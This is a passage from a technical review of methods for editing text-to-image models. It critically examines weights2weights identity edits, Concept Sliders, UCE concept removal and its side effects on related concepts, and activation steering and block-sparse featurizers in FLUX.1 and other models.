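Dravid and colleagues also showed 25 people ten sets of pictures, each containing a picture of a person and three versions edited with w2w, Concept Sliders and prompting. Participants compared two edited versions at a time and preferred w2w to Concept Sliders in 71.6 per cent of comparisons and to prompting in 87.2 per cent. These percentages equal 179 and 218 choices out of 250, which is consistent with each participant judging each pair once per set.

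Participants were asked to pick the image that met the most of three criteria: the edit should match its description, the person should remain recognisable, and the clothes and background should stay the same. One choice covers all three, so we can't tell whether w2w won because it preserved the face, left the background alone or simply made a better edit. The criteria also conflict for some edits. The instructions list face shape, "circular or oval-like", among the signs of a preserved identity, but making a face chubbier usually makes it rounder.

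If the 250 choices were independent, the margin of error on 71.6 per cent would be about six percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because there were only ten sets and one unusually good or bad edit could have swayed most of the participants. The preference over prompting is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

### Were the sliders at a disadvantage?

Gandikota and colleagues designed Concept Sliders to control attributes in pictures from a general model. Dravid and colleagues adapted them to edit one particular person by training a slider on general prompts and then adding it to that person's model. Training the slider involved no personalised models, whereas the w2w directions come from tens of thousands of labelled ones. The w2w method therefore used much more information about this task, so it is not surprising that it did better.

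They also used only sliders trained from text. The slider for narrow eyes had a CLIP score of 0.01, so by this measure it had no effect on the attribute, although it still changed the picture. A slider trained on before-and-after pictures, like the one Gandikota and colleagues made for eye size, would have been a stronger baseline.

The strength of the edits may have mattered too. Dravid and colleagues applied sliders and w2w directions with a fixed norm, calculated from the largest projection in the training set. That scale makes sense for a direction fitted to those adapters, but it may not suit a slider. Ezra and colleagues found that a slider's useful range varies by concept. Too large a scale would produce caricature, and one slider did make a man cartoonishly chubby and baby-like. Plotting identity score against CLIP score for each method, over a range of strengths, would show how much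 identity each method loses for the same amount of change.

### Several edits to one person

To make several edits, one adds their directions to the same adapter:

θ_edit = θ + α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + α₃n₃

The order of the edits makes no difference. Dravid and colleagues combine up to four, for example making a man chubby, then giving him a moustache, bigger eyes and a receding hairline. In the pictures, each new edit appears without erasing the earlier ones, and the person remains recognisable.

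The paper has no scores for combined edits, so these results depend on the examples chosen. Four perpendicular edits of equal length move an adapter twice as far as one edit, and edits whose directions partly agree move it further. The update BA also includes terms that multiply one edit's b by another's a, so edits can interact even if their directions are perpendicular. Identity scores after one, two, three and four edits would show how quickly the person becomes unrecognisable.

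Because the edits are in the adapter, the man in the example keeps all four changes when the prompt asks for a painting of him. The edits also work on people whom Dravid and colleagues had put into w2w space from a single photograph. One person becomes chubbier, another gets a pointier nose, and another gets more hair, and these edits persist when the starting noise and the prompt change. A prompt has to produce the attribute anew for each image, which may be why prompting was so inconsistent.

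Other things in the scene change surprisingly little. In one set of pictures, three edits to a woman leave the person standing beside her alone, and in another a dog beside an edited man stays much the same. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the weight space is specific to identities. The form of the adapter suggests a way in which this could happen. In cross-attention, a rank-1 update to the value matrix changes what a word contributes by

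B × (A · p)

where p is the word's vector and A · p is a single number. If training has made this number large for the placeholder "[v]" and small for other words, then changing B mostly changes what "[v]" contributes to the picture. Measuring A · p for each word, before and after an edit, would test this explanation. It can't be the whole story, because the adapters also change the self-attention layers.

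### Switching to the edited weights partway through

Dravid and colleagues can delay an edit until the early denoising steps have settled the layout, as Gandikota and colleagues can with Concept Sliders. They start with the person's original weights and switch to the edited ones at a chosen noise level T, on a scale that runs from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0. If T is 1,000, they use the edited weights throughout. If T is 600 and the steps are evenly spaced, they use the original weights for the first 40 per cent of the process.

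In their example, the image shows a man with a dog, and the edit makes the man chubby. At T = 600, the dog's face stays closer to the original than with an earlier switch, but the man gains less weight because the original weights have fixed much of his outline by then. Dravid and colleagues recommend values of T between 700 and 1,000 for broad changes to a person and between 400 and 700 for finer details.

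The evidence is again pictures, with no scores at different values of T. Delaying the edit also makes it less convenient. An edited adapter is normally a single file that works like any other, but a delayed edit requires both the original and the edited adapter, plus a program that swaps them during each run.

### A larger retriever and a faster van

The edits that enlarge a small golden retriever and turn a red van into a sports car work the same way as the face edits. Dravid and colleagues show that each edit holds across several images generated from different starting noise, so it changes the model's version of the subject rather than a single image.

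They didn't measure how often these edits succeed or what else the edits change. FaceNet only works on human faces, but for the dogs they could have used the likeness measure that Ruiz and colleagues applied to pets and objects. The van is harder to assess because turning it into a sports car replaces most of what made it that particular vehicle. One would first have to decide what the edit should preserve, such as the colour and the surroundings.

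The strength of an edit is also harder to set in such a small collection. If the fit uses every dimension of the dog space, it reproduces the labels exactly, so all large breeds, from Labradors to Great Danes, have the same projection. The largest projection then no longer identifies an especially large dog.

Even the retriever edit, which seems to have worked, may not have changed the dog's size, because a dog that fills more of the frame may just be closer to the camera. A better test would generate many pictures of the dog next to something of familiar size, such as a chair, and compare the dog's height relative to the chair before and after the edit.

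## What else changes when the weights are edited?

An edit that gives a man a beard can also change his age, his clothes or the wall behind him. In w2w, these side effects come mostly from the collection of adapters, because a direction fitted to an attribute also captures whatever tends to accompany it there. Edits to a pretrained model's own weights have side effects too, which researchers have measured more widely, mainly for edits that stop a model from drawing a chosen object or style.

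### Attributes that occur together

Labels help separate attributes that the principal components of w2w mix, provided the fit uses a suitable number of components. But attributes that usually occur together still get similar directions. Dravid and colleagues give gender and facial hair as an example. Suppose each adapter has two coefficients, one that makes a face more masculine and one that adds facial hair, and every man in the collection has a beard. The men's adapters are at (2, 1) and the women's at (−2, −1). The labels "male" and "beard" are then identical, so any method that relies on labels returns the same direction for both. Moving a woman's adapter along that direction until a beard appears also makes her face more masculine.

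Adding one beardless man at (2, −1) changes the beard direction. The beard score, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + a constant, should be 1 for the bearded men and 0 for everyone else. The beardless man differs from the bearded men only in the second coefficient, by 2, so v₂ = 0.5. He and the women should all score 0, and he differs from them only in the first coefficient, so v₁ = 0. The beard direction is now (0, 0.5), and the same reasoning gives (0.25, 0) for "male". Moving along the new beard direction can add a beard to a woman without making her more masculine, even though the collection has no bearded women.

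One beardless man is enough here because the example has no noise. In a real collection, he would be one unusual point among thousands. Even then, only people whose two labels differ help separate the attributes, however many bearded men and beardless women the collection has. This is one reason the directions for "male" and "beard" became less alike as Dravid and colleagues added adapters.

If two directions still overlap, moving along one also changes the score for the other. InterFaceGAN, the earlier method for editing faces in a GAN, partly fixes this by subtracting from the beard direction the part that lies along the male direction, which keeps the male score constant during the edit. If the two directions are identical, the subtraction leaves nothing. The person in the picture may still look more masculine even when the score is constant, because the classifier may have missed some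 of what makes a face look male.

For some labels, it isn't clear what counts as a side effect. When Grävinghoff and colleagues edit "Male", hair length, jawline and facial hair all change together. In the example Dravid and colleagues show, changing a man's gender leaves his facial structure and hair mostly the same. They fitted their direction to about eleven times as many adapters, which may explain the difference. A jawline is arguably part of what the annotators meant by "male", whereas hair length is easier to call a side effect. CelebA has no label for hair length, so anyone who wanted to hold it fixed would first have to label the adapters for it.

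### Why do two people blend when a style does not?

Adding the w2w adapters of two people blends them, because both adapters use the same directions. The placeholder word may explain how this happens inside the model. If one adds two updates to the same value matrix, the change to a word with vector p is

(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)p = B₁(A₁ · p) + B₂(A₂ · p)

Both adapters learned their person from the prompt "[v] person", so A₁ · p and A₂ · p are probably both large for "[v]". That word then contributes a mixture of the two people.

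The "Pixar" style adapter combines with a person more cleanly. Dravid and colleagues say this is because it is nearly at right angles to w2w space. An adapter exactly at right angles to that space would leave all of the person's coefficients unchanged. Most adapters wouldn't meet that condition by chance, because w2w space has about a tenth of the dimensions of the full weight space, so a random direction has about a tenth of its squared length inside it.

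However, Dravid and colleagues also trained the style on a different placeholder, V₂. The two adapters may respond to different words, which would help keep their effects separate whatever the angle between them. One example can't show whether the placeholder or the angle matters more. One way to test this would be to train a second person on V₂ and add the adapters. If the picture showed two distinct people, sharing a subspace was not the real obstacle.

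### Why do rare faces come out more ordinary?

Inverting a photograph into w2w space can lose features that are rare in the collection, because PCA keeps the directions with the most variance. If a share p of the adapters have a feature, and it moves each of them a distance d along a direction of its own, the feature contributes a variance of

p(1 − p)d²

That is 0.25d² for a feature that half the people have, and about a tenth of that for baldness, which 2.5 per cent of them have. For a feature that one adapter in 10,000 has, it is 0.0001d². Unless such a rare feature changes the weights a lot, its direction is unlikely to be among the 10,000 that w2w keeps.

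Inversion can't restore a feature if the basis has no direction for it. Suppose a person's adapter differs from the average by 3 along a common direction and by 4 along a rare one. If the space has only the common direction, the closest point in it is (3, 0). The reconstruction has the average adapter's value for the rare feature, which usually means the feature is missing. The face may still look realistic, so a viewer who hasn't seen the photograph wouldn't notice the loss.

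About 1,600 adapters are labeled "bald", which is evidently enough for a clean edit. A feature found in one adapter in 10,000 would appear only six or seven times. Dravid and colleagues suggest using a larger and more diverse collection. Diversity is probably more important, because adding more adapters from the same source doesn't change the fraction that have the feature.

### Changing what a word means to the model

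Concept removal requires only a single pretrained model, not a population of adapters. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) derive a formula for removing concepts without training. Their method, UCE, changes the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which process the words of the prompt. To remove an artist's style, for example, it makes the artist's name produce the same keys and values as the word "art".

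Let W₀ be one of the original matrices and W its replacement. List E contains each concept c to be edited, together with a target t, and list P contains the concepts x to protect. UCE looks for the W that minimises

Σ_E ‖Wc − W₀t‖² + Σ_P ‖Wx − W₀x‖²

The first sum is small when the edited concepts behave like their targets, and the second is small when the protected ones behave as before. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

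2 Σ_E (Wc − W₀t)cᵀ + 2 Σ_P (Wx − W₀x)xᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms that contain W on the left gives

W (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P xxᵀ) = W₀ (Σ_E tcᵀ + Σ_P xxᵀ)

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the left-hand bracket gives W. The bracket has an inverse only if the concepts on the two lists span all 768 dimensions of the prompt vectors. Gandikota and colleagues ensure this by also protecting one vector along each coordinate axis, which adds a multiple λ of the identity matrix to the bracket. The edit takes less than a minute.

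UCE is still used on newer models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline because it needs no retraining and doesn't depend on a particular architecture. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the same objective but produces a sparse matrix, one with many zeros.

The formula also shows how an edit spreads to other words. For a single edited concept c, let S be the sum Σ_P xxᵀ + λI. Rearranging the solution gives the change for any prompt vector z:

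(W − W₀)z = g(z) · W₀(t − c), where g(z) = cᵀS⁻¹z / (1 + cᵀS⁻¹c)

The edit thus pushes every word in the same direction, from the removed concept towards its replacement. The number g(z) determines how far each word moves.

In a simplified example, prompt vectors have only two numbers, with "horse" at (1, 0) and "donkey" at (0.8, 0.6), and λ is close to zero. Removing "horse" without protecting anything would give "donkey" 80 per cent of the push applied to "horse". Protecting "donkey" would reduce that to zero, but "mule", halfway between the two at (0.9, 0.3), would still get 50 per cent. "Foal", at (1, −0.3), would get 140 per cent, up from 100 per cent without the protection.

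Protecting one related concept can therefore increase the damage to another. 768-dimensional vectors leave more room to avoid such conflicts, but the protection still covers only the listed concepts and their weighted sums.

### How far does the damage spread?

Gandikota and colleagues removed between 1 and 1,000 artists' styles at once, each time protecting the rest of a list of 1,000 artists. They then generated pictures from captions of everyday photographs and computed FID against a set of real photographs.

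| Styles removed | LPIPS from the original model's pictures (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

With up to 100 styles removed, the pictures remain about as good and match their captions almost as well, but they differ increasingly from the original model's. The model breaks down somewhere between 100 and 500 removals. This may be partly because the protected list shrinks as more styles are removed. In a separate test with ten styles removed, artists on neither list were almost unaffected once at least 500 others were protected.

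General scores like these can miss damage to a few related concepts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore separately measures whether, for example, removing "gun" also damages "camera". *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests concepts that look alike, concepts that include one another, and concepts that people associate, such as cigarettes and lungs.

UCE's results on objects show why the choice of test concepts matters. Gandikota and colleagues used it to remove ten kinds of object one at a time, without a list of protected concepts, and checked the pictures with an image classifier. On average, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent for the removed object and rose from 78.2 to 79.8 per cent for the other nine. But the ten include a church, a French horn, a golf ball and a fish, which have so little in common that the test could hardly have detected damage to closely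 related concepts.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such damage. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 classes, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can specify one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Any of these can be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The prompts form a tree that shows which of them removing a concept should affect. Removing "car" should also remove "red car", but the model should still draw a bus or a fork.

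The tests covered six concept-removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. UCE and RECE use closed-form edits, MACE combines LoRA adapters with a closed-form step, SPM adds small adapters, and ESD and AdvUnlearn fine-tune the model. The table gives the percentages measured with CLIP. Three models that answer questions about images gave similar results.

| Model | Removed concept still drawn (lower is better) | Other concepts drawn (higher is better) | Attribute appears on another object (lower is better) |
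|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

UCE did the least damage, but accuracy for other concepts still fell by 25 percentage points. SPM removed the least and damaged other concepts the most, so the damage is not simply a result of thorough removal. All six methods did more damage to concepts closer to the removed one. For example, after "blue couch" was removed, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

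The last column of the table comes from prompts that name two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird. After an edit removes "bench", the model may draw a wooden bird. The unedited model already mixes up attributes in 35 per cent of cases, and removal adds 17 to 26 percentage points. Saha and colleagues' attention maps show "wooden" moving from the bench's location to the bird. Removal changes what "bench" contributes to the picture, but "wooden" is still in the prompt, and the model can apply it to another object.

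Concept removal is also sometimes incomplete. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between making removal robust and limiting its side effects.

### Is some damage unavoidable?

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that robustly removing a concept must affect related concepts if the model represents them in overlapping ways. They measure the overlap in activations, not in weights. For each concept, they record the cross-attention activations that many prompts produce at one layer, halfway through denoising. The overlap κ is the share of these activations that lie close to an activation from a related concept. It is 0.89 for "dog", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle".

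None of the thirteen methods tested combined strong removal with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO, a fine-tuning method that removes concepts very thoroughly, scored 32 for preserving concepts related to "castle" but only 2 for those related to "dog". SEOT, one of the gentler methods, had an average preservation score of 85 over five removed concepts.

The theory assumes that the chance of drawing a concept changes by at most L for each unit that the activations move. Reducing the chance from 1 to ε then requires moving them by at least (1 − ε)/L. Wang and colleagues conclude that the activations for other concepts must move by at least κ(1 − ε)/L on average. This bound doesn't prove that pictures of the other concepts get worse, because the assumption also allows activations to move a long way without any visible effect, so the evidence for damage comes from experiments.

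The results also depend on what counts as a separate concept. The relatives of "dog" include puppies and labradors, while those of "castle" are other buildings, such as palaces and fortresses. A model that can no longer draw dogs shouldn't draw labradors either, so STEREO's score of 2 partly reflects successful removal. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by treating subclasses as part of the concept to remove. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test for "horse", and STEREO visibly degraded both.

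Some of the overlap between concepts arises inside the image generator. Wang and colleagues found no measurable overlap among the prompt vectors of T5, a text encoder used in FLUX, for any of their five concepts, but removing a concept from FLUX still selectively damaged related ones. The number g(z) in the UCE formula depends only on prompt vectors, so it can underestimate this damage.

Styles may be harder to isolate than objects. For each concept removed, *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) examined 24 others: eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant. Removing an object mostly harmed close concepts, while removing an artist's style affected a wider range. This makes sense because a style can apply to almost any subject. Protecting a list of closely related concepts therefore prevents less of the damage when removing a style.

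### Choosing a replacement

In the UCE formula, the push is proportional to W₀(t − c), so a replacement t close to the removed concept c should disturb other concepts less. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compared seven replacements, including a synonym, related concepts, a broader class, unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. A closely related concept preserved the others best in all five groups of concepts tested. Unrelated concepts did about as badly as the empty prompt. A replacement can also be too close, since a synonym would hardly remove the concept.

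In the same experiments, removing a concept usually affected only a few others. But "bell cote" and "oboe" got worse whichever concept was removed, so similarity to the removed concept can't explain all of the damage.

*UnHype* (2026), which uses a network to generate LoRA adapters that remove concepts, shows similar effects. Replacing "chain saw" with an empty prompt turned pictures of hand saws and power drills into strange textures, but replacing it with a suitable broader class left them intact. Replacing "golf ball" with an empty prompt removed the metal heads from golf clubs.

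UCE can also change how often an attribute appears, without removing anything. To balance the genders of doctors, it replaces the vector for "doctor" with

t = c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for "male" and "female", and α₁ and α₂ set how much of each to add. Changing one profession can affect others, so Gandikota and colleagues edit in rounds and protect each profession once it is balanced. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from equal numbers fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 means perfect balance.

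Balancing one attribute can still skew another. The original model generated men in 48 per cent of pictures of "a black person" but 96 per cent of those of "a native american person". An edit that made doctors more racially diverse by adding Native Americans could therefore also raise the share of men.

UCE affects many prompts because they all pass through the matrices it changes. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2025) try to edit more selectively by estimating how much each weight contributes to a concept. They find that some weights promote the concept and others suppress it. Switching off the promoting weights removes the concept, and switching off the suppressing ones strengthens it. They report that the model retains its knowledge of other concepts. Since damage is worst among closely related concepts, a test like Saha and colleagues' would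 show how selective these edits are.

### A dark lamp and a bright wall

Edits can also change too little. David Bau, one of the developers of UCE, and his group found a single internal number that controls lamp brightness in a GAN that generates images of bedrooms. When they changed this number while the model ran, the lamps dimmed or brightened as intended, but the light they cast on the wall stayed the same. This was activation steering, but a weight edit that affected only the lamps would also leave the light on the wall unchanged. About twenty other internal numbers controlled subtler lighting effects. In bedrooms with two lamps, both changed together, and the researchers found no number that controlled only one.

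LPIPS can give better scores to edits that make this kind of mistake. An edit that turns off a lamp but leaves the wall brightly lit stays closer to the original picture than a realistic edit that darkens both. Similarly, a w2w edit could score better if it made a man chubbier but left his reflection in a mirror thin.

A diffusion model may handle such effects better than a GAN because each denoising step takes the unfinished picture as its input, so a lamp that goes dark early can affect how later steps draw the wall. Switching to the edited weights late would leave fewer steps for the wall to darken.

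## How does activation steering work in image generators, and what shapes does it find?

Activation steering changes a model's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs. David Bau's group dimmed the lamps in a GAN's images by changing a single activation, but steering a diffusion model usually means changing thousands together. To do this, a program adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at chosen layers and denoising steps. The simplest way to find the vector is to compare the model's activations for prompts that include a concept with its activations for prompts that don't.

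### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose the concept is the cartoon dog Snoopy. One writes pairs of prompts such as "a park" and "a park with Snoopy", runs both from the same starting noise, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average of x⁺ − average of x⁻

Here x⁺ stands for the activations when Snoopy is in the prompt, and x⁻ for the activations when he isn't. In later runs, the program replaces each activation x with x + αv to add Snoopy, or with x − αv to remove him.

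Averaging removes differences that are specific to one pair. For example, if an activation had two numbers, and adding Snoopy changed (1, 4) to (3, 5) in one pair and (6, 2) to (8, 1) in another, the differences would be (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), so the changes in the second number cancel. But a change that occurs in every pair stays in v, so if the model always draws Snoopy with a doghouse, subtracting v will tend to remove doghouses too.

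Concept Sliders also start from a difference between prompts, but they measure it in the model's noise predictions and train an adapter to reproduce it. Activation steering uses the difference in activations directly, without training new weights in the generator.

### Removing Snoopy from FLUX.1

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) applies this method to FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter generator trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into a picture over several steps. In the first 19 blocks of FLUX.1's transformer, the prompt and the image are separate lists of vectors that exchange information through a shared attention operation. CASteer, an earlier steering method, added its vectors to the outputs of cross-attention layers. FLUX.1 has none, so *SHIFT* had to add its vectors elsewhere.

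They steer the prompt's vectors as these leave each of the 19 blocks. Each block adds an update to its input. Suppose a vector is a single number that enters a block as 1 for the neutral prompt and 3 for the prompt with Snoopy, and the block adds 2 and 5 respectively, giving 3 and 8. Changing only the neutral prompt's update from 2 to 5 would give 1 + 5 = 6, which leaves out the difference of 2 that existed before the block. Adding the full difference of 5 to the neutral prompt's 3 gives 8.

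That argument applies to only one block and one pair of prompts. If the correction after the first block were exact, the second block would receive the right prompt vectors and need no correction, yet SHIFT steers all 19 blocks. It also rescales each vector to its original length after every change. A test on removing nudity provides better support for steering at this location. Steering the block outputs left 85 nudity detections, compared with 97 for steering the attention outputs, and did less damage to ordinary pictures.

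SHIFT uses a separate direction for each of the 512 prompt positions in every block, about 30 million numbers in total, rather than a single direction per concept. In a version that steered the attention outputs, Konovalova and colleagues averaged these into one direction per block. At the same nominal strength, steering with the averaged directions lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.3 to only 22.8, compared with 15.9 for separate directions. SHIFT also steers a single vector that summarises the prompt and influences every block.

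The strength of the edit to the blocks depends on the prompt:

α = γ × c × p/(1 − p)

The user sets γ. c is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to between 0 and 0.15. A small classifier estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations, and SHIFT caps the odds, p/(1 − p), at 20. For an unrelated prompt, c is often 0, in which case SHIFT does not change the blocks.

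### What did SHIFT remove, and what else changed?

For nudity, Konovalova and colleagues combined 15 descriptions of people with nine contexts to make 135 neutral prompts, then paired each with a copy that added the word "nudity". They tested the resulting vector on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. On FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version that needs only four steps, a detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering and 105 with it. Most of the 612 were in a group that includes feet, armpits and bellies, but the count for breasts and genitals alone fell by about the same proportion, from 200 to 34. On 5,000 captions of ordinary photographs, FID rose only from 31.6 to 31.9.

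The method also works on prompts that don't name the concept. Only 72 of the I2P prompts mention nudity, even by a generous definition, and on the others steering cut detections by 73 per cent in FLUX.1 dev, the slower version. The vector for Snoopy also worked on "Charlie Brown's dog" and "Schulz's beagle character". Konovalova and colleagues didn't test prompts that an attacker had optimised to get round the steering.

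The Snoopy vector was made from 20 prompt pairs, and its effect was checked on five other subjects. FID here measures the distance between the steered images and the originals, so a lower value is better for these five.

| Subject of the prompt | CLIP score, original | CLIP score, steered | FID from the original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.01 | 14.38 | 281 |
| Mickey | 26.72 | 25.46 | 72 |
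| SpongeBob | 27.94 | 27.34 | 75 |
| Pikachu | 27.15 | 27.00 | 54 |
| Dog | 24.62 | 24.36 | 65 |
| Legislator | 21.89 | 21.28 | 57 |

The five other subjects still match their captions almost as well as before, but the pictures have changed considerably. When Konovalova and colleagues steered only the summary vector, the FIDs for the same five subjects were between 12 and 25. The factor c should protect unrelated prompts, but a version without it had FIDs of 41 to 62 and removed Snoopy almost as thoroughly. It is therefore doubtful that c protects other subjects when only one concept is removed. Konovalova and colleagues say it matters mainly when several concepts are removed at once.

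SHIFT is much less precise with small details. At the strongest setting tested, the share of pictures with glasses fell from 93 to 52 per cent, with hats from 90 to 48 per cent, and with smiles from 72 to 47 per cent. The rest of the picture also changed more as the steering got stronger, with the average LPIPS outside the object's area rising from 0.27 at the weakest setting to 0.54 at the strongest. Konovalova and colleagues acknowledge that removing something may alter the composition, pose or background. They also show SHIFT adding smiles and making old people look young, but only in example pictures.

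### Early steps and shared directions

Another experiment restricted the Snoopy vectors to some of the blocks or to some of the four denoising steps.

| Blocks steered | Steps steered | CLIP score for Snoopy (lower means better removed) |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 28.0 |
| all | all four | 18.7 |
| all | first two | 18.8 |
| all | last two | 26.5 |
| early | all four | 21.7 |
| middle | all four | 24.9 |
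| late | all four | 26.2 |

Steering in the last two steps achieved practically nothing, scoring 26.5, the same as steering the summary vector alone. In a separate study, *Diffract* (2026), Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov traced which internal features influence FLUX.1 schnell's output, and found that the prompt's share of that influence falls from 90 per cent in the first step to 5 per cent in the last. This also explains why Konovalova and colleagues could calculate the vectors at the first step and reuse them throughout. Concept Sliders work best when they are off during the earliest steps, which set the layout, because they should leave the layout alone, whereas removing a character means changing it.

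The directions are fairly stable across related models. The nudity vectors from the fast and slow versions of FLUX.1 have an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for vectors of different concepts. Vectors from the fast version worked almost as well on the slow version as its own vectors, leaving 156 nudity detections instead of 152. This is a favourable case, since the fast version was trained to imitate a larger model from the same family. The method itself also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where it cut nudity detections from 267 to 29.

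The vectors for some concepts point in nearly the same direction. For six unsafe categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, the similarities between vectors range from 0.81 to 0.96. FLUX.1 may therefore represent unsafe content along one main direction. But the researchers built all of these vectors by adding a word to the same 135 prompts, so some of the similarity may come from the effect of adding any word. Comparing them with vectors for harmless words such as "sunshine", made from the same prompts, would show how much of the similarity comes from the procedure.

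### Finding concepts without naming them

Subtracting averages only works for a concept that somebody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for recurring directions in a large collection of activations. It rebuilds each activation as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where d₁, d₂ and so on are learned directions, usually many more than there are numbers in x, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt activation while allowing only a few of the coefficients z to differ from zero. This restriction encourages each direction to stand for something specific. To find out what a direction means, researchers look at the pictures, and the places in them, where its coefficient is large. They can then steer by adding a multiple of the direction at those places or elsewhere.

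In *One-Step Is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs on the updates made by several transformer blocks in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. SDXL Turbo can produce a picture in a single step, so they didn't have to deal with activations that change from one step to the next. One block mainly affected composition, another added local detail, and another controlled colour, lighting and style. Adding or removing individual SAE directions changed the picture accordingly. The SAEs also worked on the four-step version and on the original SDXL without further training.

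An SAE still represents each concept with a single number, the strength of that concept's direction. This works for concepts that vary only in strength, but many also come in different kinds.

### From lines to subspaces

A curve's orientation, for example, can take any value around a full circle, so no single direction can represent it. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. An SAE trained on its activations similarly learns one direction for each slice of the circle, a pattern researchers call tiling.

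In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replace each direction with a block of several directions that span a small subspace. Their block-sparse featurizer either uses a block to reconstruct an activation or switches it off. An active block's coefficients can take any value, positive or negative. Their overall size shows how strongly the concept is present, and their proportions show which variety of the concept the activation represents. For example, a block of two directions can represent a curve at any angle θ with the coefficients (cos θ, sin θ).

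Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The matching block recovered an average of 93 to 97 per cent of each shape's variance, depending on the version of the method, while an ordinary SAE recovered 53 per cent. The researchers built the data from the kind of shapes the method looks for, so the result confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

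For real activations, the methods were compared by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Picking 10 of 1,000 blocks with three directions each takes about 78 bits, whereas picking 30 of 3,000 separate directions takes about 239. On DINOv3, a vision model that analyses images but doesn't generate them, the description was shortest with two to four directions per block.

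They also gave each block 16 directions and found that it used about three on average, as measured by stable rank, which is the block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest direction. A line has a stable rank of 1 and an evenly covered circle has 2. But a shape can span more dimensions than its stable rank. In InceptionV1, one block covers all curve orientations along a path, a one-dimensional manifold, that winds once around one plane, twice around another and three times around a third. These planes hold 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. If each plane's share is split evenly between its two directions, the stable rank is only about 3.4, although it takes all six dimensions to hold 89 per cent of the variance.

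DINOv3 also has a block whose overall size tracks the true brightness of a scene, which Fel and colleagues found by rendering twelve three-dimensional models while moving the sun. This kind of scene-wide property was missing in the GAN example, where the lamps dimmed but the wall stayed bright. The result shows that a vision model represents lighting, but not that a generator can be steered to change it.

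Goodfire, the company behind this work, also applied the method to SDXL. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, shows pictures made by moving from point to point within a block. One block produces pretzels with different twists and braids. Another varies the brim, crown and orientation of a hat, and a third varies the milk pattern, spoon and cup in pictures of coffee. These examples show that a subspace can hold many versions of one concept, but the post gives no measurements of how precise the edits are. The coffee block, which both moves the spoon and redesigns the cup, also looks a lot like the principal components of w2w, which mix several facial attributes.

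*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that blocks also divide manifolds into pieces, so they don't completely solve the problem of tiling. A block may therefore represent only part of a concept, and the average of three dimensions may partly describe pieces rather than whole concepts. The paper proposes a different rule for choosing the active blocks.

### A curve through wavy hair

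Steering along a straight line assumes that the halfway point between straight hair and coily hair is wavy hair. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this in FLUX.1 by prompting for the intermediate stages. For hair, they used "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily", keeping the starting noise and the rest of the prompt the same. They did the same for other ordered concepts, including age, weather, the phases of the moon and a caterpillar's development into a butterfly.

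Butt and colleagues recorded the update that the last of the 19 blocks makes to the image's vectors. When they deleted this update, the pictures no longer followed the attribute in the prompt. For every concept, the activations for the intermediate stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. The score for this deviation runs from 0 for a point on the line to 1 for a displacement at right angles to it. It was usually above 0.7, from which they conclude that at most 30 per cent of the displacement lies along the line. If the score is a ratio of lengths, as their term "residual norm" implies, the limit is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71 per cent, and the path is still bent but much less than their figure suggests.

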